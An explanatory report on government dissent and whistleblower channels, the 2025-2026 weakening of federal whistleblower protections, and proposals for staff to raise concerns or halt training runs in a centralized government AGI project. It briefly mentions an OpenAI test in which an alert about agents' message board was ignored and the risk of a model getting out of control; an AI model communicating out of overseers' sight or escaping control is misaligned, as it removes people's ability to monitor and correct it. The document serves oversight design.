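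The dissent process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, is a better template for technical disputes about AI. A panel of at least three people reviews each dissent. They preferably come from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and one should come from a list the dissenter provides. A dissenter can stay anonymous by working through a surrogate. In 2019 an employee objected to a decision about reactor fuel, lost, appealed, and persuaded the commission to clarify its rules. But most cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days, and an AI company may release several models in that time.

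NASA usually puts a decision on hold while someone contests it, but a manager can go ahead by formally accepting responsibility for the risk. The right to appeal to the top of the agency would address one of the failures before the Challenger launch, when the officials who made the final decision never heard the engineers' objection.

Many employees are afraid to use these channels. In a 2016 survey of people who had submitted a Differing Professional Opinion, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used the Non-Concurrence Process said it had led to a worse performance rating. The samples are small because few people use either process, and the surveys measure what people believed had happened to them. Some former officials told POGO that staff could easily object in less formal ways, so low use does not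 prove that staff are afraid.

Staff who use the Dissent Channel are sometimes punished for it. In 1994 the US ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used it to oppose her position on a visa. An inspector general confirmed the retaliation the following year. Smith received a formal reprimand but kept her post.

It is unclear whether the law protects government employees for using a dissent channel. The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids punishing an employee for using "any appeal, complaint, or grievance right granted by any law, rule, or regulation". The Office of Special Counsel told the Project On Government Oversight that it was "untested" whether this clause covers dissent channels, since it has usually applied to formal grievances and legal complaints. If an employee used a dissent channel to report a substantial and specific danger,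 the act would protect the content of the message anyway. The uncertainty matters most for an employee who only thinks a decision is unwise, and who may have no protection except the agency's promise not to retaliate. If an inspector general finds that the agency broke that promise, the inspector general can only recommend a remedy.

Intelligence agencies can record a disagreement in the assessment itself. The best-known example is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department's experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. Both were right, but the invasion still went ahead. The public version said only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, not that they included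 the government's own experts on enrichment.

A dissenting note takes little effort and leaves a record that people can check later. But agencies issue the notes, so an analyst who disagrees with their own agency must first persuade its leaders.

That analyst can go to an analytic ombudsman, an official who looks into complaints of bias or political pressure. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman for the intelligence agencies, reported to the Senate on problems in assessments of foreign interference in the 2020 election. Analysts working on Russia complained that managers were holding back their findings, while some working on China were reluctant to let their findings support Trump's policies. The report reached Congress two months after the election, too late to correct what officials had heard before the vote. It also showed that analysts themselves can distort a warning, so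 an ombudsman for AI assessments would need to examine the dissenters' work as well as their managers'.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

All these protections depend on officials who can investigate an agency without fearing its leaders. President Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, although the statute allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Dellinger sued but dropped the case after an appeals court let the removal take effect.

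The administration also removed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which then had too few members to decide appeals for about six months. By June 2025, disclosures and complaints of retaliation were both surging, according to PEER's *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025). PEER is an advocacy group for public employees that criticizes the administration, and some of the rise may reflect the mass dismissals of that spring. Either way, more people needed these bodies just as their leaders were losing their jobs. The offices still accept reports, but an inspector general who knows that others lost their jobs has a reason to avoid a finding that would anger the president.

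On 3 June 2026, President Trump moved about 8,000 career employees whose jobs influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. In his order, he called the change essential to democratic self-government, and the government argues that it needs to remove poor performers from these jobs without long delays. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that these employees lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. They also lose the protection of the statutory ban on retaliation, which excludes policy-making positions.

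The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the civil service, says employees moved into Schedule Policy/Career keep their protection from retaliation, but their own agencies will enforce it instead of the Special Counsel. "The whistleblower protections are there," OPM director Scott Kupor said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* argues that trusting agencies to police themselves is not enough. An agency with fair leaders might handle a complaint well, but an employee needs protection most when the leaders want her gone, and those leaders would now control the process that decides her case.

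Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's appendix. Commerce is among the five departments with the most, though the count doesn't show how many are at CAISI. Kupor said that 97% of the positions are at the top grade of the general pay scale or above, so a junior tester is unlikely to hold one. But the list does include technical jobs, such as those of epidemiologists and other health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

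The order covers far fewer people than the 50,000 the government first expected, but a senior official said the president could add more later, according to E&E News' *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order*. In its instructions, OPM has treated even working with unpublished policy proposals as a possible reason to include a job. A CAISI tester whose results feed into rules for releasing models could fit that description.

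Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the category in several lawsuits. They argue that the law's exception for policy-making jobs was never meant for career staff like these, and that the government cannot take away job protections without notice and a hearing. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Washington on 24 June, challenges both OPM's rule and the president's order. No court appears to have ruled on the category by early December. Bednar thinks the government may have started with mostly senior posts because including them is easier to defend in court, and expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to the challengers than the lower courts.

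The administration has also dismissed people outside the new category by claiming that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, overrides civil service law. In June the full federal appeals court that hears most civil service cases took the rare step of agreeing to consider this claim, according to Wagner's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026). Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reports that in October Judge Jesse Furman of New York rejected the claim, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reports that in early December another judge let an immigration judge's challenge to such a dismissal go ahead. These cases could matter more to Lena than the new category because the Whistleblower Protection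 Act is part of civil service law. If the government wins, it could try the same argument against any federal whistleblower.

### Proposals for a government AI project

Some people expect the US government to take over development of the most powerful AI and run it as a single project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out how staff could raise concerns if this happened, without taking a position on whether it should.

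The project would have a dissent channel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, open to both employees and contractors. Anyone who wanted to stay anonymous could use a surrogate. Congress would state explicitly that whistleblower law covers the channel. It might also protect disclosures that staff reasonably believe would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of requiring a substantial and specific danger. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one.

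The boldest proposal is to let any member of the technical staff stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord. A designated colleague would carry out the request. The requester might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with an expert board. This would have helped in the OpenAI case, where on-call staff received an alert about the agents' message board and let the test continue.

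Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an insider could use the power to stop a run for sabotage. The alternative is to let staff only request a pause, which a separate team would have to review quickly. This would reduce the risk of sabotage but take longer, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast a model could get out of control. Honest mistakes would probably waste little time. If each of 500 staff stopped a run by mistake once every 50 years, and each pause lasted an hour, the project would lose about 10 hours a year. A saboteur would have to stop runs repeatedly to do much damage, and would soon attract attention.

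Almost any disclosure might make a catastrophe slightly less likely, so the broader legal test could protect someone who gave a model's design to a foreign government, sincerely believing that this would slow a dangerous race. Congress could prevent that by applying the test only to reports made to the board, an inspector general or Congress.

Changing the Whistleblower Protection Act would also achieve little if the government placed the project inside an intelligence agency, which the act excludes, or moved its staff into Schedule Policy/Career. A single project would leave its staff with fewer options than company staff have now. A researcher who resigned in protest could not join a rival laboratory in the United States, and could say little in public if most of the work was classified.

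Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. The board could vote to stop the project while the president believed China was about to overtake it. The president could replace the board's members, as he replaced the inspectors general, unless the law limited his power to dismiss them and the courts upheld that limit.
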